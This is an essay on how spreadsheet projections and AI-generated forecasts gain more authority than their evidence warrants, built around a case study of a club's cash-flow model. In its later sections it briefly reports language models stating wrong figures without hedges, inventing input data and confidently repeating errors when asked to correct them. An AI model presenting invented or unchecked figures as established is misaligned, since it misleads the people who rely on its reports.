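# Do AI-generated forecasts and plans gain unearned authority in organisations, as spreadsheet projections do?

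## What it means for a projection to be reified

A sales manager guesses that revenue will grow by at least 8% next year and types the figure into a spreadsheet. A colleague uses it in a chart for a slide deck. A month later the finance director quotes the number to the board as "the forecast", and nobody in the room knows it was a guess.

Writers on spreadsheet risk call this reification, which means treating a model's tentative output as an established fact, so that it carries more authority than its evidence supports. The word comes from philosophy, where it means treating an abstraction as a concrete thing. In the month between the spreadsheet entry and the board meeting, people copied the guess but didn't test it or gather more data. Organisations can now also request forecasts and plans from language models, AI systems that generate text and often code or whole workbooks. Their answers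 arrive as finished prose, which raises the question of whether they gain unearned authority in the same way.

### Projections, forecasts and plans

The manager typed a projection, a figure for the future that follows from stated or hidden assumptions. If revenue is £10 million and grows by 8%, it must come to £10.8 million. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which someone can later score against the outcome. A plan is a proposed course of action, such as opening a second warehouse, and it usually rests on projections.

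American accounting rules draw a similar line between forecasts and projections. *AT Section 301*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines a financial forecast as what management expects to happen, to the best of its knowledge and belief. A financial projection is management's answer to a "What would happen if . . . ?" question, and at least one of its assumptions need not come true. Only a forecast is suitable for general use, meaning distribution to people who are not negotiating directly with the people who prepared it. A banker in direct negotiations may receive a projection because she can ask about it, but an investor reading a prospectus cannot ask and should get one only as a supplement to a forecast. A board looking at a number on a slide is often closer to the investor's position than to the banker's.

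Population statisticians have had less success with the distinction between projections and forecasts. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traced it to the 1940s, when an unexpected rise in the birth rate embarrassed the official agencies that published estimates of future population. People still wanted the numbers, so the agencies began calling them projections, meaning only what followed from stated assumptions, which protected the agencies from blame. Users continued to read them as forecasts, usually without examining the assumptions. They had some reason to, since a census bureau was unlikely to publish numbers that nobody could use or choose assumptions it thought unreasonable.

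Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, call the distinction between projections and forecasts false. They point out that a projection is correct by definition unless someone gets the arithmetic wrong. But demographers publish only a few of the many projections they could compute, and surely choose the central one because they think it is the most likely, so a reader who takes it as a forecast has understood them well enough.

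That seems right for the middle line of a population chart. It works less well when a projection rests on an assumption chosen for some reason other than its likelihood. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which prepares budget figures for the US Congress, projects federal debt at 120% of GDP in 2036 if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. But laws change, and CBO reports that a single 2025 act raised its projected deficits by $4.7 trillion, while higher tariffs lowered them by $3.0 trillion. That did not make the previous year's baseline a bad projection, but anyone who had quoted it as a forecast was claiming something it did not support.

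A figure's authority is how far people believe it and let it settle decisions. Its warrant is how much belief the evidence and track record behind it justify.

### Where the idea comes from

The complaint dates back at least to 1984, five years after the first electronic spreadsheet program, VisiCalc, came out. In *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, an essay for *Harper's*, the journalist Steven Levy (1984) described executives who built imaginary businesses on their screens and tended to forget that they were imaginary. He wrote that because a spreadsheet looked authoritative, and a computer had done it, "the hypothetical models get accepted as gospel". Mitch Kapor, whose company sold the rival program Lotus 1-2-3, told him that a person looking at the final results could not know the rules behind them unless somebody explained. An accountant said that "things take on greater weight" in graphs.

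Some people did not defer to their spreadsheets. Levy retells the story of Maxwell, a restaurant owner who ran fifteen scenarios to decide on a renovation and found that even the best would earn him little more than a money market fund. He dropped the renovation but kept the restaurant because he loved it. Maxwell seems to have believed the figures without letting them decide whether he should stay in business. Levy thought a corporate executive who did the same could lose his career. Belief is therefore only part of a projection's authority, and a survey that asks people how likely they think a number is will miss whether they let it decide what they do.

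In *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb describes how a projection becomes reified. Before computers, he argues, projecting was tedious work with pencils and erasers, and people doubted the results. With a spreadsheet, anyone can extend a sales projection indefinitely by dragging cells. Once on a page or a screen, the projection "takes on a life of its own", loses its vagueness and becomes "what philosophers call reified, invested with concreteness". In the prologue, he similarly criticises experts who project oil prices thirty years out when they cannot predict next summer's. He suspects that projections take hold through anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls later estimates towards it. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people look at a wheel of fortune and then estimate how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen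 a low number guessed low, although they knew the wheel was random. Taleb extends this finding to sales projections, suggesting that people produce a number to calm their uncertainty and then hold on to it, which is a reasonable guess.

Grenville Croll, of the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, followed up the remark in *The Reification of an Incorrect and Inappropriate Spreadsheet Model* (2018). He found a few passing mentions of reification in the literature but no documented experience of it, so he documented the case of a small British club that declined to spend its money because of a 35-year cash-flow model. He lists eight properties that information acquires, and may not deserve, once someone loads it into a spreadsheet: believability, correctness, appropriateness, concreteness, integrity, tangibility, objectivity and authority.

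The list is a little untidy, since concreteness and tangibility are nearly the same. It also mixes qualities of the model that a reviewer can test for (correctness, appropriateness and integrity) with ones that depend on the reader (believability and authority). It is still a useful checklist, because one can ask of each item whether anybody did the work that would justify it.

A bigger difficulty is that all three writers mostly describe a change that happens at once. Levy's businessmen accept the model because of how it looks, Taleb says the projection becomes reified as soon as it is on the page, and Croll says information acquires its properties when it is loaded. Croll describes a slower process only in his closing advice, where the disputed model is "seeping deeper and deeper into the organisation" while its critics are still preparing their case. It is a separate claim that belief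 grows as a figure passes from person to person, and the three writers assume this more than they show it.

### Error, deceit and deserved trust

A reified figure need not contain a mistake. In the club's case, an outside reviewer found no major errors in the workbook. The problem was its assumptions and the weight the committee gave to the result. By contrast, Levy mentions a Texas oil and gas company that fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model caused it to lose millions of dollars on an acquisition, which a correct model would have prevented. Errors and reification often occur together, since people rarely look for mistakes in a number they already believe.

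Someone who deliberately misrepresents a projection knows that it is misleading. Levy repeats William Greider's account of David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who ran the president's tax and defence plans through an economic model, got unprecedented deficits, and changed the economic assumptions. Stockman knew the new figures were unreliable, but his readers may not have. People who have never met whoever doctored a projection can reify it like any other.

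Strong belief in a forecast is often justified. Some forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that the events they call 70% likely happen about seven times in ten. A board that treats such a forecaster's 70% as a 70% chance is not reifying it. People can also believe a forecast less than the evidence warrants. Keyfitz recalls that accurate forecasts of falling school attendance and rising numbers of pensioners went unheeded.

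### Measuring the gap

Let b be people's belief in a figure after a given number of retellings, and w its warrant. The reification gap is b − w. Suppose the claim of at least 8% growth deserves 60% confidence. Its first reader, who opens the manager's spreadsheet, holds it at 70%. After the slide deck and the finance director's summary, the board holds it at 90%. Writing b₀ for the first reader's belief and bₙ for belief after n retellings, the gap splits in two:

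bₙ − w = (b₀ − w) + (bₙ − b₀)

90 − 60 = (70 − 60) + (90 − 70)

The first 10 points are over-belief on sight. The next 20 are reification by circulation. Only these count as reification in the strict sense, which requires the gap to widen as the figure circulates while the evidence stays the same. The evidence must stay the same because new evidence can also change the gap. If two quarters of sales come in on target, w might rise to 85, and the board's 90 is then only 5 points too high, although no director has changed his mind.

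Splitting the gap also makes part of it measurable. Nobody can observe w for a one-off sales figure, and sensible people will disagree about it, but w does not appear in the second bracket. To measure reification by circulation, an experimenter can therefore hold the evidence fixed and ask comparable readers at different points in the chain how likely they think the claim is to be true.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured something similar to the first bracket. Participants saw a question with a language model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The calibration gap is the difference between this estimate and the probability that the model had assigned to the answer, which participants could not see. In the paper's illustrative example, the reader's estimate is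 0.95, the model's probability is 0.46, and the answer is wrong. The model's probability stands in for w here, which is fair only to the extent that the model is well calibrated. Participants also read each explanation first-hand, so the comparison is relevant to the 10 points but not to the 20.

### Three questions for the evidence

Studies of individual readers can show whether people over-believe AI-generated forecasts and plans on sight, and there is some reason to expect that they do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites research on witness testimony, in which people rely on how confident a witness sounds even when the account contradicts itself, and suggests by analogy that AI text may be compelling for the same reasons.

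Showing that belief in an output grows as it circulates requires evidence that follows a figure through several hands. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* also reports that reliance on expressed confidence seems to get worse in groups, but a committee discussing one document differs from a chain of people passing on a number. The closest description of an AI version is philosophical. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every factual check passes, but the main causal judgment merely repeats an earlier scholar. Later papers and platforms then cite the report as an established interpretation. Jing calls this "standing substitution", in which people take a real but limited pass as sufficient grounds for a stronger claim, add no matching evidence, and drop the original limits. The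 essay concerns humanities scholarship and has no measurements, but the pattern it describes is strict reification.

One test is whether people still believe a figure after an error in it is found. Suppose the sales manager forgot a departing client, and correcting this lowers w to 40. If the board's belief drops only from 90 to 85, the gap grows from 30 points to 45 even though belief fell. A figure can fail this test even if it gained no authority as it circulated, because people are slow to give up a number they have planned around.

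### What a language model does when someone asks for a forecast

When asked for next year's sales, a language model builds its reply piece by piece, at each step choosing what *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes as a very likely next word given the request. Steyvers and colleagues cite several studies in which the probabilities inside a model track fairly well whether its multiple-choice answers are right, so *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes too far in concluding that a model separates more likely from less likely continuations but not true from false. However, the reader of a chat reply sees only the words. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gets probabilities from a model in two ways, by asking it to write down a score from 1 to 10 or by reading off how likely it finds the words "Yes" and "No".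 An ordinary user gets at most the written score. The wording of a reply is a poor guide to the model's internal probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. In the question-answering tests of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, meaning no word or note limiting how strongly to take the claim.

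A purpose-built system can do much more. The one in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether company takeovers will complete, first uses research agents to collect cited evidence. The forecasting model then starts from how often past deals went through, weighs the evidence for and against this one, and produces five separate forecasts, and the system keeps the median. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) has the model state a base probability with its method, data and key assumptions before making any adjustments. Either procedure may produce the same words as an off-the-cuff chat reply, "about 70% likely", and someone who receives only those words in an email cannot tell how the number was produced.

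## A 35-year spreadsheet that stopped a club from spending

Volunteers run the club, which has between 50 and 100 members. Croll keeps it anonymous and refers to its equipment only as "technical assets". It owns its premises, has no debt, and in 2016 held £115,000 in cash, a little more than in 2004. Members had asked for newer equipment for several years, informally and through resolutions at annual general meetings, but according to Croll the chairman and directors "procrastinated at every opportunity". Eventually the chairman commissioned a financial review, and two committee members built a cash-flow model in Excel covering 2016 to 2050.

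The board saw the charts in October 2016. Under each of three assumptions about income, they showed the club running out of money in the medium term, whether or not it spent a net £40,000 on another piece of equipment. A few days later the chairman wrote to the members that the committee had unanimously decided not to buy the equipment, at least until profits improved significantly. He added that the committee would keep using the model, whose "objectivity" would help it make informed decisions.

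### What the modellers typed in

The model started with an estimated bank balance of £110,000. For each year, it added income and subtracted the cost of major repairs, replacements and improvements to the building. It left out both routine running costs and the fees members pay each time they use the equipment, on the assumption that the fees would cover those costs.

The spreadsheet used annual incomes of £4,000, £8,000 and £12,000, before depreciation and one-off items. No note explained where the £8,000 came from, and the other two figures were formulas that multiplied it by 0.5 and 1.5. The three lines on the chart therefore showed only a guess and two multiples of it, though lines fanning out from a common starting point look like a range of likely outcomes.

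The costs were more detailed. The first piece of equipment on the list was due an £18,000 refurbishment in 2020, a £50,000 replacement in 2040 and another £18,000 refurbishment in 2050. The modellers had asked suppliers about figures like these. They assumed that the club would run every item until it wore out, get nothing for it and buy another of the same value. They applied inflation of 2% a year and drew in a safety balance of £30,000, which also rose with inflation.

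Assuming 2% inflation was an ordinary choice, although Croll objects that inflation had averaged nearer 3% over the previous twenty years. *RPI, CPI and CPIH*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, explains that 2% is the government's target.

### The challenge

The first people to object, including Croll, had not seen the model. They downloaded the club's 2015 accounts from the public register and pointed out that the club had over £350,000 in net assets and that its current assets, mostly cash, had grown by £16,000 in a year. The modellers asked for a meeting the following evening. Croll admits that nobody remembers the meeting exactly, but he is certain that the modellers defended the model with undue confidence and mentioned no testing. They sent him a copy of the model the next day.

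About half of the workbook was unused. It contained a short revision history and a few cell notes, but no other documentation and no sign that anyone had tested it. That was careless but normal. In *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry* (2019), a survey of university staff who handled money and student records, 22 of 37 people said they never tested the spreadsheets they created, and only four said they always did.

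In January 2017 the objectors sent the chairman and treasurer a test script, a list of exact keystrokes that anyone could follow. It had three tests:

- Find how much cash the club would need in 2016 to still have its safety balance in 2050. The answer was £442,000, four times what it had.
- Change inflation from 2% to 3% and look again. The answer rose to £639,000.
- Move the second refurbishment of the first asset from 2050 to 2051, just past the end of the model. The cash needed in 2016 fell by £35,000.

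Croll uses the last result to demonstrate an "edge effect". A refurbishment in 2050 would keep the equipment going for decades afterwards, but the model charged its full cost to the years before, so the result depended on the year in which the model ended.

The size of the change also shows that the spreadsheet leaves out interest on the club's savings. The refurbishment costs £18,000 in 2016 prices, which grows to about £35,000 after 34 years of 2% inflation. The club would need the full £35,000 in 2016 only if its money earned nothing until the bill came in 2050. If its savings kept up with inflation, £18,000 would be enough. This omission also explains why the requirement jumps when inflation rises by one point, since future bills grow and the savings set aside for them do not. Leaving out interest had some basis, because the club had left a bequest in the bank since 2001, and Croll estimates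 that inflation had reduced its purchasing power by about £69,000, less a little interest. But a committee planning for 2050 could have chosen an account that paid more interest.

### What the officers replied

The chairman conceded that the model should have discounted future sums and that nobody had carried out a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs one at a time to see how much the result changes. He called the model flawed "to this extent" but thought it still helped to focus attention on how to run the club's finances.

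The principal modeller made two sensible points. The draft accounts for 2015–16 showed a profit higher than £8,000, and because the model was sensitive to this number, he asked, "What's the right long term number?" He also agreed that the £50,000 for a replacement should be net of the old equipment's resale value.

The director who had worked on the model was less accommodating. He wrote that the club needed cash to buy things, "rather than theoretical profit or liquidating current assets". The objectors answered that the club's equipment had a book value of zero, so selling it would produce a profit that the club had to report by law, but they got no reply. They were right about the accounting, but the director also had a point, because the club would have to replace any equipment it sold in order to stay open.

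Another committee member wrote that "basing decisions on a flawed model would be foolish". The chairman and treasurer never responded to the test script, and Croll found no evidence that either ran it.

Croll estimates that challenging a reified model takes at least three to six times as long as building it. The challenger has to review the model, obtain and check the source data, perhaps build a rival model and review that too, and then explain the differences to people who may not be interested. Croll gives no record of hours, so this is only his impression. Testing a model at the start would take much less time. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, reports that programmers spend between 25% and 40% of their development time on testing. If the club's model took ten days to build without any testing, testing at that rate would have added three to seven days.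 By Croll's estimate, challenging the model afterwards would take at least 30 to 60 days.

In large deals, spreadsheet models are checked before closing, when checking is cheap. Croll's earlier paper, *A Typical Model Audit Approach* (2007), describes audits in the City of London that take from 25 hours to many hundreds, and the deal does not close until the audit is finished. The members of the leisure club had no such rule to protect them.

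### One replacement at several prices

Most of the technical argument was about discounting. Discounting means working out how much money today would grow into a given future sum at a chosen rate of return. At 6% a year, £100 today becomes £106 next year, so £106 next year has a present value of £100.

Take the £50,000 replacement due in 2040, 24 years after the start. The modellers inflated it at 2%:

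£50,000 × 1.02²⁴ ≈ £80,000

Croll discounted it at 6%:

£50,000 ÷ 1.06²⁴ ≈ £12,000

Both lines use the same piece of equipment and the same supplier's quotation, and the arithmetic in both is correct. If prices rise by 2% a year, the club will pay about £80,000 in 2040. The figure misleads only when someone compares it with a bank balance in 2016 pounds, which is easy to do when both are on one chart. The modellers projected future bills in future money, as any budget does, but their error was to let the bills grow while keeping the savings fixed. Croll describes them as having used a negative discount rate, "contrary to centuries of tradition", which is a debating point.

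The £12,000 is also flawed because it leaves inflation out of the costs but includes it in the discount rate. Croll calls his 6% a nominal rate, meaning that it includes inflation, and says that the UK government traditionally used it. A nominal rate should be applied to prices that include inflation. The model's costs were in constant 2016 prices until its inflation setting raised them, and Croll replaced the 2% in that setting with −6%. To be consistent, he should have discounted the £80,000, which gives about £20,000. With the 3% inflation that he preferred, the result is about £25,000, twice his figure.

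He also seems to have misremembered the government's rate. Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, records a minister's answer that the Treasury's 6% real rate, meaning the rate after inflation, dated from 1989. Hansard (2003) shows that a real rate of 3.5% replaced it. If Croll had called his 6% real, his calculation would have been consistent, but the rate would have been fourteen years out of date. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) warns officials to apply its rate only to values already adjusted for inflation. In November 2026 the government lowered the rate again, to 3%, as the University of York (2026) reported.

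| How to treat £50,000 due in 2040 | Result |
|---|---|
| Inflate at 2% (the modellers) | £80,000 |
| Discount at 6%, ignoring inflation (Croll) | £12,000 |
| Inflate at 2%, then discount at 6% | £20,000 |
| Discount at 3.5% real (HM Treasury, February 2026) | £22,000 |
| Discount at 3% real (the rate announced in November 2026) | £25,000 |

Even the last two rows are only a guide. The government chose its rate for weighing costs and benefits to society, and the rate does not measure what a small club can earn on its savings. If the club keeps its money in an account that pays no interest, it will need the full £80,000.

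### Was the club really making £18,000 a year?

In his rival version of the model, Croll also replaced the modellers' annual income figure of £8,000 with £18,000, his estimate of what the club had earned each year between 1996 and 2016. With that income and the 6% rate, the chart showed healthy balances through to 2050, even after an immediate purchase. He concluded that the club could "easily" afford the equipment its members wanted, and that the modellers had underestimated its income by more than half.

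The £18,000 is a twentieth of £361,000, which has four parts:

| Part | Over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Surplus in the accounts | £25,000 |
| Depreciation added back | £126,000 |
| Present market value of the equipment | £150,000 |
| Building improvements charged as expenses | £60,000 |

The first two total £151,000, or about £7,500 a year, close to the modellers' £8,000. Both annual figures are before depreciation.

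The £150,000 is what the club might get from selling its equipment once, so it doesn't belong in yearly income. Adding back the depreciation has already cancelled the equipment's cost, so including the £150,000 counts the sale proceeds without subtracting what the equipment cost. Spread over twenty years, it comes to £7,500 a year, which Croll's version continues for 35 years. By 2050 the club would have received over £260,000, in 2016 prices, from equipment worth £150,000. A fair model would enter a resale value in the year of each sale, as the principal modeller had more or less offered to do.

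There is a better case for adding back the £60,000. The model listed future building improvements as separate costs, so deducting improvements from past profits as well would count them twice. Adding them back gives about £10,500 a year, which is above the modellers' central figure but within their range, and well below £18,000.

The income figure matters more than the dispute over discounting. An extra £10,000 a year, rising with inflation at 2%, adds up to about £500,000 by 2050. If the £442,000 in the first test was based on the modellers' central income, the extra money would cover all of it without any discounting. With only an extra £2,500 a year, the club would still need over £300,000 in 2016 to pass the same test. So Croll's optimistic chart depends mainly on an income figure that his own table does not support. The high discount rate also improves the result, because it shrinks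 late sums the most, and many of the big bills come late while income arrives every year.

He defends the 6% by calculating that the club's capital had grown at 5.4% a year since 1996. But the final total includes a capital reserve of £138,000 that was not there at the start. This appears to be the 2001 bequest, which is not a return on investment. Without it, the growth rate is just under 4%.

The projection still had flaws. The modellers assumed that savings would earn nothing and equipment would sell for nothing, and they considered only one strategy, which was to use everything until it wore out. They also didn't compare their projection with twenty years of accounts. The comparison would not have proved that the club could pay its own way, because outside money had helped pay for its last big round of replacements, and a donor had recently given half the cost of another item. But it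 would have made the committee ask whether these gifts, which the model left out, were likely to stop.

Paying £40,000 out of £110,000 would also have left the club £70,000, more than twice its safety balance. The predicted insolvency came from bills years or decades away, which the club might postpone or reduce. The model predicted insolvency with or without the purchase, so declining to buy did not solve the problem. If the committee had fully believed the charts, it would presumably have done something more drastic, such as raising the fees, but Croll mentions no such step. The officers had resisted buying equipment before anyone built a model, so although they may have deferred to the spreadsheet, they may instead have welcomed it as support for a view they already held.

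### What one case can show

In *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, Flyvbjerg (2006) argues that people can sometimes generalise from a single case, depending on what it is a case of and how it was chosen. His best examples are cases in which a theory failed where it was likely to hold, or held where it was likely to fail. Sociologists tested the claim that prosperous British workers were losing their class identity in Luton, where high wages made it most likely to be true, and found that it was false even there.

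It is unclear whether the club was a likely or an unlikely place for a spreadsheet to gain unearned authority. Its committee circulated detailed minutes, its accounts were public and the model was small, so an unwarranted projection should have been easy to dislodge. But volunteers with little training in finance may be especially likely to defer to a spreadsheet. Croll came across the case rather than choosing it for either reason, and he was one of the people who wanted the committee to change its mind.

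This case study needs some caution, though Flyvbjerg may be right that case studies in general do not tend to confirm what the researcher already thought. Croll chose which emails to quote and where to cut them, and nobody can ask the chairman for his side because the club is anonymous. Croll's counter-model shows the risk. He has written about spreadsheet error for years, but his projection had a doubtful income figure and a mismatched discount rate, and it supported the purchase he favoured.

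Facts that go against an author's interest, or that other people put in writing, are more reliable. The chairman praised the model's objectivity before anyone had tested how it responded to its inputs, and he later admitted that nobody had done so. This shows that a committee can let an untested projection settle a decision, but not how often this happens or whether the same officers would have said no without a spreadsheet.

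The case is mainly evidence about whether a model's authority survives correction, and less about over-belief or growth in circulation. This model's authority partly survived. The chairman and one other committee member accepted that the model was flawed, but Croll reports no reversal of the decision. The officers had some reason to persist, since the critique urging them to give up a weak model was itself wrong about their income figure. But it was not reasonable to ignore the test script, which consisted of keystrokes and required no agreement about discount rates.

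On the first question, the only evidence is how quickly the committee adopted the result, and its earlier reluctance to spend could explain that just as well. As for circulation, the conclusion did pass from two modellers to a board and then to the members, but nobody measured how much people believed it at any stage. A former treasurer complained that the "doom and gloom spreadsheet" had "permeated the soul" of the club, which sounds like growing authority, but he plainly didn't believe it himself. Neither did the objectors, who first heard the result after it had passed through the board.

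## How spreadsheets and AI systems produce a figure, and what a reader can inspect

The club's model was a spreadsheet, so anyone who ran the objectors' test script would get the same £442,000. If the officers had used a language model instead, it might have produced a few paragraphs, which nobody can recalculate, or a workbook that looked much like theirs.

A smaller sum makes these easier to compare. A company earns £10 million a year. Its sales manager expects sales to grow by 8% a year, and expects customers worth 4% of revenue to leave each year. If the 8% applies to the customers who stay, revenue in the third year is

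£10m × (1.08 × 0.96)³ ≈ £11.15m

Someone who subtracts the 4% from the 8% and applies 4% growth gets £11.25m, while someone who assumes that the 8% already allows for departures gets £12.60m. All three people calculated correctly, but their answers differ by up to £1.45m.

### Building the spreadsheet by hand

The manager types her inputs into cells B1 to B3. The starting revenue comes from the accounts, the loss rate from customer records, and the growth rate is her guess. In B5 she writes a formula for the first year:

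`=B1*(1+B2)*(1-B3)`

The formulas for later years multiply the previous year's revenue by the same two factors. Excel calculates £10.37m, £10.75m and £11.15m. It will give the same results tomorrow or on another computer, unless a cell depends on something that changes, such as today's date. If she raises the loss rate to 8%, third-year revenue falls to £9.81m.

A spreadsheet can give the same result every time and still be inaccurate. Grossman (2008), in *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems*, separates inaccuracy in the inputs, in the model and in the spreadsheet that implements it. Someone who perfects the formulas but neglects the inputs and the model gets "exact computation of low-quality, inaccurate outputs". From teaching and from talking to spreadsheet users, Grossman also suspects that people investigate a model mainly when its result surprises them, which he calls expectation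 bias. If he is right, a manager would examine a wrong figure close to what she expected less carefully than a correct one that surprised her.

A typical error occurs when someone copies a formula and Excel shifts its cell references. Suppose the manager writes the second year's formula in C5 as `=B5*(1+B2)*(1-B3)` and copies it one cell to the right. The copy takes its growth and loss rates from C2 and C3, which are empty, and Excel treats empty cells as zero. Revenue in the third year therefore comes out at £10.75m, the same as in the second. A flat third year is plausible, so a board looking at the chart could easily miss the error.

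Anyone who clicks on a spreadsheet cell can find a mistake in its formula, but few people reading a chart will do so. *Calculation View* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) argues that spreadsheets "excel at showing data, while hiding computation". Excel's formula bar shows one formula at a time, and the option to display all formulas cuts off long ones at the edge of the cell. A reference such as B2 also doesn't show that the cell contains a growth rate. The researchers built a pane that lists the formulas beside the grid, and in a study with 22 people it improved their performance at writing and debugging spreadsheets.

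Even a perfect list of formulas would not show why the manager chose 8%. A reader needs a note giving the reason, and the club's modellers left no such note for their £8,000.

### Asking for the answer in prose

The manager could instead type her three numbers into a chatbot and ask for revenue in the third year. Her question doesn't specify how the growth and the losses combine, so the reply depends on how the model interprets it. If she leaves out one of the numbers, the model may ask for it, search the web or supply a plausible value. *FinVeriQA* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, includes a small test of the last possibility. Mistral-7B, a small model, was wrong by 210% on average when asked for the current share prices of ten companies without any data. It got all ten right when it was given the live prices.

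A language model can also write a total without calculating it. Mistral-7B gave a number for every financial calculation in the *FinVeriQA* tests and was right on 29% of them. In one case, it reported a 6.83% rise when the company's figures had fallen by 9.44%. A newer small model, Ministral 3 8B, got 72% right, but its wrong answers about changes always left out the minus sign. A reader cannot tell from the words "up 6.83%" that the figure wasn't calculated.

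Larger models do better, especially when they write out their working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models answering with little or no written reasoning were excellent at addition but poor at multiplication and exponentiation, the operations used in compound growth. Long reasoning improved the results but took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) for a single calculation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did poorly at adding long numbers, mostly because they misaligned the digits or carried wrongly. Revenue figures are probably too short for these addition errors to matter much.

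A model that can run code doesn't need to do arithmetic in words. The *FinVeriQA* system uses the programming language Python to compute every number it displays, and these calculations had no errors in the tests. If a chatbot does this and shows the program, the reader can rerun it, which makes the prose forecast nearly as easy to inspect as a spreadsheet.

But a program that computes 10 × 1.08³ exactly still leaves out the departing customers. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) lists errors that exact arithmetic would not fix. Models filled in missing data inappropriately, skipped intermediate steps, and in one case gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. When users asked for a correction, the models often confidently gave one that repeated the original mistake. So the manager can't rely on asking the chatbot to check itself the way she could rely on opening the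 cell in her spreadsheet.

The reader also cannot look inside the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how they do most of what they do. If the reply includes no code or written working, the reader can inspect only the answer and any explanation the model gives.

### Would it give the same answer twice?

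A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can set this randomness to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that even then, commercial services do not reliably give the same answer each time.

How much this matters depends on the question. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model made a forecast three times from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between the survey responses, and the rest came from reruns. The size of the differences between reruns depends on how widely the forecasts vary overall. If the forecasts had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10 percentage points, reruns of a single forecast would still have a standard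 deviation of about 2 points. In the revenue example, lowering the growth rate from 8% to 6% gives £10.54m in the third year, and raising it to 10% gives £11.78m.

An AI agent can reach opposite yes-or-no conclusions when it analyses the same data twice. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed identical data several times to judge whether it contained a predictable pattern. Two runs disagreed in 12%, 15% or 20% of cases, depending on the model. A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent. When the data contained a faint real pattern, all three of its runs agreed only 15% of the time.

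*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes that researchers look for a similar distribution of outputs rather than identical output. They should record the exact model version, prompt, settings and date, run the task several times, and report how much the answers vary. The manager could do the same by asking the same question ten times and giving the board the range of answers. If she forwards only the first reply, the board can't tell how wide that range is.

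Recalculating a finished spreadsheet repeats only the arithmetic, while rerunning a prompt also redoes the choice of assumptions and method, so comparing the two unfairly favours spreadsheets. It would be fairer to compare rerunning the prompt with asking a second manager to build the spreadsheet from scratch. Grossman notes that business schools routinely see students build very different models for the same simple problem. Two people given the manager's brief might well arrive at £11.15m and £12.60m, but unlike the AI system, each would leave a file that others could open.

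### Asking an AI system for the workbook

An AI-written workbook seems as convenient as a chatbot and as open to inspection as a spreadsheet. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Excel and new financial data integrations* (2026), OpenAI promises that calculations run in Excel itself and that ChatGPT links its answers to the cells it used. Anthropic describes similar links in *Use Claude for Excel*, and says that Claude can change an assumption while keeping the formulas intact. According to Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?*, Copilot users can choose between Claude and GPT models to edit their workbooks. Once the formulas are in place, Excel does the arithmetic, and the file recalculates as reliably as one a person built.

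The same request may not produce the same file. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili, 2026) tested Excel AI, a popular add-on to ChatGPT, using the older model ChatGPT 4o. Dates in one of its workbooks suggest the tests took place around June 2025. Seven of eight very simple prompts produced correct, reusable models. The eighth, about how much a man spends in a month on apples he buys every day, referred to a price and a daily quantity but gave no value for either.

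Excel AI invented 30 days of plausible prices and quantities, and entered each day's cost as a typed number instead of a formula. It then added a column that multiplied each day's cost by the number of apples a second time. The daily costs add up to about $160, but the cell labelled "Total Spending" showed about $1,352. Further runs of the same prompt produced different workbooks.

A longer problem, about bidding to build a wall, gave mixed results. Excel AI first returned the right numbers but no formulas, although the prompt had asked for them. When the researchers accepted its offer to make the sheet dynamic, it produced a model they would have praised a student for building. When they tried again without their standard instructions and accepted the same offer, Excel had to repair the file before opening it, and some of the formulas were wrong or missing. The tool also changed during the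 three months of the project, presumably because the vendor was improving it.

AI systems persistently paste results into spreadsheets without formulas, though the results are often correct. In *MBABench*, a benchmark of financial spreadsheet tasks, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) found that the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT tended to do this. In one trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude computed the output elsewhere and filled the columns with finished numbers. If an AI system did this with the revenue example, the cell for the third year would contain only the number 11,145,126. That figure is correct, but if someone doubled the loss rate, the cell would still show £11.15m when it should fall to £9.81m. A reader who clicks on the cell can at least see that the formula is missing.

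Excel's preview function COPILOT also let users put a prompt in a formula and displayed a language model's reply in the cell. Microsoft told users not to use it for numerical calculations and warned that its answers might change on recalculation. The company withdrew it on 14 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*. Workbooks keep old results as stored values, but those cells show an error if they recalculate. Someone who inherits a workbook may therefore see a number and its prompt but be unable to generate the number again.

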